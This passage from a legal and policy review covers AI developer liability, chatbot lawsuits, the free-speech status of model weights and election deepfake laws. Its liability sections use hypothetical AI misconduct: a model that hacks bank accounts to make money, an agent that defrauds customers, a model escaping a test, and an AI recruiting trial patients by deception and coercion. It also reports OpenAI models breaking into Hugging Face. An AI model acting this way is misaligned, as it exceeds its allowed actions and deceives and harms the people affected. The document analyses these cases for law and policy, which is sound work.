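In the second case, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer would argue that it could not have predicted this, but that defense is weak if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The victims would still have to identify the precaution that a prudent developer would have taken. They might also fail to show injury if a court treated the stolen money as purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan considers a similar case, in which a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer, and concludes that existing negligence law offers no remedy.

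Under strict liability, these victims would not have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care, but strict liability would apply only if a court first classed the model's release as abnormally dangerous. The developer would then argue that it no longer controlled the model, which is more convincing for downloaded weights than for a model running on its own servers.

In the third case, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it or adding effective safeguards, and someone uses it to build a worm he could not otherwise have built. Courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and developers who publish warnings about misuse would find it hard to deny that it was. Some judges would still refuse the claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to suits against gun manufacturers, where states have differed and some courts have protected manufacturers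 even when the misuse was foreseeable. Strict liability is weakest here, because the company has released the model and a criminal did the damage.

The example also assumes factual cause, which a real victim would have to prove. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI.

### A supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They wanted tort law to supplement regulation, and would probably have chosen regulation if they could have only one. But the United States had little regulation of frontier models, and tort law could fill the gap until regulation arrived.

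They also saw reasons to keep tort law afterwards. Courts can judge each accident on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Courts usually treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, but following the rules does not automatically excuse a defendant, so developers have a reason to do more than the rules require.

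They name serious limits. Cases take years and usually end in settlement, which leaves no precedent. Election interference and similar social harms seldom produce an injury that a court will recognise. Because liability influences each company through its own estimate of its risks, the boldest developers may be the ones who most underestimate the danger.

Very large harms present another difficulty, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a hypothetical firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. A $300 million safety measure that removed the risk would benefit society, but the firm would save money by going without it. Strict liability does not close this gap, because the firm's wealth still limits what it can pay.

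Legislatures could fix some of the other weaknesses. The article suggests statutes that settle when a developer is liable for enabling misuse, who bears the burden of proof, how damages are divided between developers and other companies, and when especially reckless conduct justifies damages above the actual loss. Most usefully, a statute could specify the precautions that reasonable care requires.

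The article also warns that negligence law may discourage companies from investigating their models, because claimants could later use the records against them. Legislatures could require the investigation, count it in the developer's favour, or impose strict liability for certain risks so that claimants would not have to prove carelessness.

### Weil's case for putting liability first

Weil had already argued for strict liability in his assessment of SB 1047. That summer he replied to the three authors in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), which describes AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that developers impose on other people. He argues that liability makes developers bear this cost and leaves them to find the cheapest precautions, which they can do better than a regulator. He responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability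 deters only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that the government can subsidise valuable research directly.

Weil proposes addressing harms too large to pay for by awarding punitive damages in near-miss cases, where the harm is small enough to compensate but the conduct that caused it could easily have led to catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients through deception and coercion. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing that $2 billion among the patients would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

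Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and courts dislike such high multiples. Courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could remove them.

The remedy also depends on near misses happening, as he concedes. In the illustration above, a court could take at most $10 billion from the firm after a near miss. The firm already expects to lose $100 million through the catastrophe itself, so the near miss would need a probability of at least 9 percent to add the other $900 million in expected losses.

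Compulsory insurance, which Weil had already wanted in SB 1047, avoids that dependence. He now explained that a developer could not deploy a model unless it could buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself. An insurer covering the illustrative firm's whole $100 billion risk would have to charge at least $1 billion, so the firm would face the full expected cost before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may find risks this uncertain impossible to cover. If nobody offers a policy, the requirement works much like a ban, which Weil seems prepared to accept.

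Weil overstates the disagreement in one respect. He criticises the three authors for suggesting the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of nuclear power companies and requires them to insure, as a possible model for AI, but their article cites the act only as an example of a legislature changing tort law. He accepts that liability cannot handle election interference, competitive pressure between laboratories or a government takeover of AI development, and would use regulation or other policies for those problems.

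The main disagreement is over who should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. An abstract by Chen et al. partly supports each side. In their economic model, liability that exceeds the actual harm can improve welfare for ordinary losses, but regulation can do better against extreme risks.

### Judging people or products

Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, wanted courts to examine the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thought compute thresholds, products liability and strict liability all drew attention to the technology and let engineers distance themselves from the harm. Three days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Choi welcomed its duty of reasonable care but said courts could hear negligence claims without the bill.

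Deciding how much care to require was harder. Software engineers have never agreed on what reasonable development practice is. Doctors and lawyers also disagree, and courts hold them to customary care, which allows a practitioner to follow any established school of practice. If some AI laboratories relied on outside testers and others on automated tests, a jury applying reasonable care could find one method inadequate, while under customary care both would be acceptable if both were established.

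Choi thought customary care was arguably the better fit while methods were changing fast. Experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But only a few companies build frontier models, so this standard would give them considerable influence over their own obligations. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already worried about the close ties between those companies and the field's leading experts.

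Choi also disputed the economic case for strict liability, which assumes that developers know best how to reduce harm and will use that knowledge if they have to pay for the harm they cause. If they don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, he argued, strict liability only punishes them and produces no safety information. Weil also assumed that developers lack this knowledge, but argued that the prospect of paying would make them do the research. Who is right depends on whether that research would find affordable precautions in time. Choi conceded that strict liability is still the better policy for anyone who thinks AI is not ready for public release.

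Catherine Sharkey of New York University argued in her primer, Sharkey (2024), *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that products liability was among the most promising approaches because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself. Her longer article, Sharkey (2024), *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses medical products as its model because federal regulation and private suits both govern them and can inform each other.

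### Certification in exchange for protection

By April 2025, Ball had a fuller plan than the presumption of user responsibility he had suggested with Rozenshtein. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that a developer should probably pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to liability for customers' misuse. He argues that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse of it is foreseeable.

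Ball also expects claimants to pursue the richest company in the chain, regardless of who is most to blame. He thinks negligence would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer could always have taken the extra precaution of keeping the weights closed.

Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one and undergo annual audits. In return, nobody could sue them in tort over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose that protection if it broke the standards or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If a private body overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

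The comparison with telephones is imperfect because Ball's own list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, which nobody expects of an electricity supplier. A year earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had objected to conditional shields more generally, arguing that a company that is safe from suits once it meets the standard has less reason to exceed it, so safety practices may stop improving. Ball relies on competition between the private bodies to keep standards rising.

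### Lawsuits since 2024

The 2024 articles discussed worms and bioweapons, but most of the suits that followed concern conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed a products liability claim over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design. The companies agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

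By contrast, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California court would not extend products liability to addictive features of social media platforms. In March 2026 the jury in that case still found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing those features, which harmed young users. The case was about social media, but it supports Choi's view that a negligence claim can succeed where the definition of a product is an obstacle to products liability. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

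OpenAI faces the largest group of claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve coordinated cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. In one of them, *Raine*, the parents argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Plaintiffs in such suits also plead negligence, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

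A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the misuse case. The claimant says ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The 2024 authors expected these arguments about foreseeability and third parties. The facts are less favourable to the claimant than those in their example, in which the criminal could not have acted without the model.

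Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it covers internal testing, stolen weights and many open-weight releases, which products liability would miss. He wants courts to extend negligence so that developers owe a duty of care over some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also wants juries to be able to infer carelessness from a plain malfunction alone, such as a model urging a child to commit suicide. California has already removed one obstacle with a statute that bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

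Ramakrishnan is now more pessimistic than he and his co-authors were in 2024 about using liability rules to correct developers' incentive to avoid investigating risks. He argues that no change to those rules can adequately fix it, and that regulators or neutral experts must make sure companies investigate. Weil's punitive damages could strengthen the incentive, because a developer's own alarming test results would be excellent evidence for a larger award.

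State governments have begun to sue as well. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and private claimants filed five more that week, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

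## Free speech law, open model weights and election deepfakes

Executive orders, state statutes and tort judgments must all comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. A court hearing a challenge under the amendment first decides whether the rule restricts speech, which includes words, music, images and some symbolic acts. If the rule restricts only conduct that carries no message, the challenge normally fails.

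If the rule restricts speech, the court decides how strictly to review it. A rule that depends on what someone says, such as a ban on criticising the mayor, faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom manages. A rule that has another purpose and burdens speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must burden speech no more than necessary.

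### Are model weights speech?

In a joint comment to the Commerce Department's consultation on open-weight models, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics and civil society organisations warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. They cited cases in which courts had treated computer source code as speech. In a 4 April reply, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argued that those cases do not protect weights.

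The best-known case is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm and asked the State Department for permission to publish it, because export rules covered encryption. The department refused. A district court ruled that his source code was speech, and suggested that even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was protected language. The Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, but only on source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

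In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order burdened speech only incidentally.

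Rozenshtein concludes from these cases that code is speech only when its role in communicating ideas outweighs its role in making a machine do something. Otherwise almost everything would be speech. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are meant for machines rather than people. Developers do not publish billions of numbers for other people to read, and even an expert has to run the model, or analyse it with other software, to learn what the numbers do. He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, such as seismograph readings, which the First Amendment may protect even though they are just as unreadable. He answers that people use weights mainly as part of the instructions for running a model.

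He concedes two exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, much as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He expects this to matter little because most people use models on a company's servers. The First Amendment would also apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

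On 26 July 2024, Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also lectures at Columbia Law School, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from that summer in which a majority of the justices said that compiling other people's speech can itself be protected expression, even when a social media company does it with algorithms.

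Paradis separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights. He argues that the algorithms are instructions, so rules on distributing them should usually face intermediate scrutiny. The weights are data representing a huge body of human speech, which people selected and arranged so that the model would portray the world in a certain way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. If the training text is speech and choosing it is editorial judgment, he argues, the resulting model deserves the same protection.

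He does not think it matters that people can't read model weights, since they can't read the marks on a CD either. He accepts that a CD reproduces its recording faithfully, while a model abstracts from its training text and does not convey definite ideas the way a sentence does. But he finds no existing legal doctrine that makes this difference decisive.

Rozenshtein wrote about distributing the weights of any machine-learning model. Paradis wrote only about language models, but he also covered rules on their size, design and training. They disagree on whether a government restriction on releasing a language model's weights must pass strict scrutiny. Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment usually does not apply to such a restriction because of what weights do, while Paradis argues that strict scrutiny applies because of what went into them.

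Rozenshtein's April article leaves open how courts should treat rules on training. In a later Lawfare article, which Paradis quotes, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield go further and argue that weights will almost never be any human being's expression.

Paradis is most convincing about rules that depend on a model's opinions. He describes Chinese audits that check whether models express approved ideas, and a similar American law would plainly target speech. His argument is weaker against a compute threshold, which applies regardless of the training text's content. *Corley* shows that a court can accept that code is speech and still choose the more lenient test. A court could therefore agree with Paradis about what weights are and still uphold a limit on releasing dangerous ones.

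### The NTIA report and the benefits of openness

The government's own advisers recommended no restriction in 2024, so it did not need to settle that argument. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received 332 comments in the consultation. It published its findings on 30 July in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024).

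The agency assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. If a closed model or a textbook gives an attacker the same help, releasing the weights adds little risk. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for concern, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew.

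The report acknowledges that, under this plan, evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had released a model that had it, too late to restrict that model. The NTIA's partial answer was to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. That delay can serve as a warning period if officials test the closed models promptly.

In *Open-Access AI*, published on 25 October, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) questioned the benefits of open model weights. They objected to a comparison that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made between his company's Llama models and Linux, the open-source operating system. They argued that Llama's licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids certain uses, and that Meta withheld the training data.

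The missing data matter most, because without them someone who downloads Llama can fine-tune it but cannot retrain it from the beginning or change its basic architecture, whereas an outside programmer can rewrite Linux or start a rival version from its source code. The article compares this to having a cake without the recipe. Outsiders can also find flaws in the model, which helps safety, but they often cannot trace a flaw to its source. Nobel and colleagues also worried about competition, fearing that smaller firms would build products on Llama while Meta controlled the model's later development.

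That was a reasonable worry about Llama, but strong competition has since come from Chinese companies that train their own open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings in July 2026 placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the top three models. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights but planned to do so within days. Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that slightly older open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

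The American and Chinese governments were then both moving towards restrictions. American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The Treasury Secretary said the US could impose sanctions or use the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on its own companies' models. Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

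Uren opposed an outright American ban. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware. The episode weakens Rozenshtein's assumption that cloud access is nearly always enough, though it does not establish a constitutional right to the weights.

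An Entity List designation would not in itself stop Americans from downloading a model. But a ban on downloading or sharing foreign weights would put the dispute between Rozenshtein and Paradis before a court.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Deepfakes raise a different constitutional problem, because a fake recording of a politician usually counts as speech under any definition. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. According to the League of Women Voters, the caller ID pointed to a prominent local Democrat, Kathy Sullivan, and the message gave her personal number for opting out of future calls.

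Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the robocall. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. Kramer hired a magician, Paul Carpenter, who imitated Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs. According to League of Women Voters material on the case, Kramer said that this took less than 30 minutes.

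On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC (2024) announced that it had made such voices in robocalls illegal, but *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that callers may still use them if they follow the existing rules for recorded calls. Those rules generally require the recipient's prior consent for a call to a home line.

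The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying caller ID, so a human impersonator could have faced the same penalty. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. WBUR (2024) reported that the FCC had first sought $2 million.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI.

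The League and three voters did better in a civil suit, which required less proof. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge calculated $2,500 in damages for each voter under federal telephone law and state election law, then tripled that amount because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognised the fake and voted anyway. The judge also recommended a nationwide order barring Kramer from, among other things, making automated election calls with convincingly faked recordings of people who had not consented. McAuliffe (2025) approved the recommendation that November in *Order*.

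The judgment is a weak precedent because Kramer never answered the suit, so the court took the complaint's factual allegations as true. It has also been hard to enforce. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's fine.

### Why a broader ban is harder to defend

Twenty states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2024, according to MTSU's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. In California, Governor Newsom signed two bills on 17 September 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2839 banned people from distributing materially deceptive election content around an election, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove it. Both exempted satire and parody, but R Street Institute's *New California ‘deep-fake’ laws threaten political speech* predicted that courts would apply strict scrutiny because the laws restricted political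 speech.

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued the same day. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Judge John Mendez accepted on 2 October that deepfakes posed significant risks, but blocked enforcement of AB 2839 except for one part on audio. His reasons included the law's breadth and its focus on content.

In August 2025 the judge struck down AB 2655, relying on the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, rather than the First Amendment. CalMatters (2025) reported that he also indicated he would reject AB 2839.

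The robocall rules avoid most of the difficulty. The telephone law applies to recorded calls without consent, whatever candidate or opinion they promote, and the caller ID law applies to lies about who is calling. A court can enforce both without deciding whether a political message is misleading. Kramer could still have argued publicly, in his own voice, that Democrats should skip the primary. AB 2839, by contrast, required officials and judges to decide which political content was deceptive and which was permissible satire.

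R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* (2024) distinguishes falsehoods about candidates from falsehoods about how, when or whether to vote. Banning only the second kind would restrict far less political argument. Defenders of California's approach reply that preventing voter deception is a compelling interest, and that a law limited to deliberate impersonation can be narrow enough. The robocall rules would not cover the same fake recording if it were posted on a social media site.

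Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau concluded, in an abstract carried by LexBlog, that the First Amendment might defeat most state efforts beyond mandatory disclaimers. But labelling requirements can fail too. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge ruled against Montana's election deepfake law on those grounds in September 2026. The ruling stopped the state from enforcing the law against one former lawmaker and his political committee, O'Neil (2026) reported in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*.

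### Fears and evidence from 2024

Before the 2024 election, people worried most about a convincing fake that appeared too late for anyone to refute it. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording circulated in which a candidate seemed to discuss vote rigging and higher beer prices. His party lost, and an expert quoted by Michigan Public (2024) found it plausible that the fake had affected the result, though that is well short of proof.

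*How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), a Lawfare podcast of 12 March 2024, discussed the danger of deepfakes. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University thought they differed from older propaganda because they were increasingly realistic and many people could make them in huge numbers. A fake that people believed for only 24 to 72 hours might be enough at a critical moment. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University worried about the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when people stop trusting recordings and a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. He argued that telling the public to believe nothing was therefore a poor remedy.

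The host, Eugenia Lostri, pointed out that crude photo editing can also lower trust, and doubted that anyone could trace unrest to a single video. The podcast was mainly about whether democracies should make deepfakes themselves, for example to prevent an imminent genocide or to influence an election that an autocrat was about to steal. V. S. Subrahmanian, also of Northwestern, wanted to keep the option for rare and carefully reviewed cases. Byman thought honesty was generally the better policy, and warned that even a successful operation might later leak and damage trust.

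A week before the presidential election, in *How CISA Is Working to Protect the Election*, Jurecic, Lostri and colleagues (2024) interviewed Cait Conley of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose election work included planning for deepfakes.

The Brennan Center found that the feared large-scale AI disinformation campaigns had not materialised, nor had AI-assisted attacks on election infrastructure, though it believes deepfakes are gradually eroding trust in elections. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* also concluded that generative AI had changed the information landscape less than expected, but noted that it was used in last-minute attempts to deter voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also urges calm.

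These findings cannot rule out small effects in close races, or a slow loss of trust that would not show up in any single election. They also describe the tools of 2024, which were weaker than today's. But they matter in court, because a state defending a broad ban under strict scrutiny has to show that the harm is real and that a narrower rule would not prevent it.
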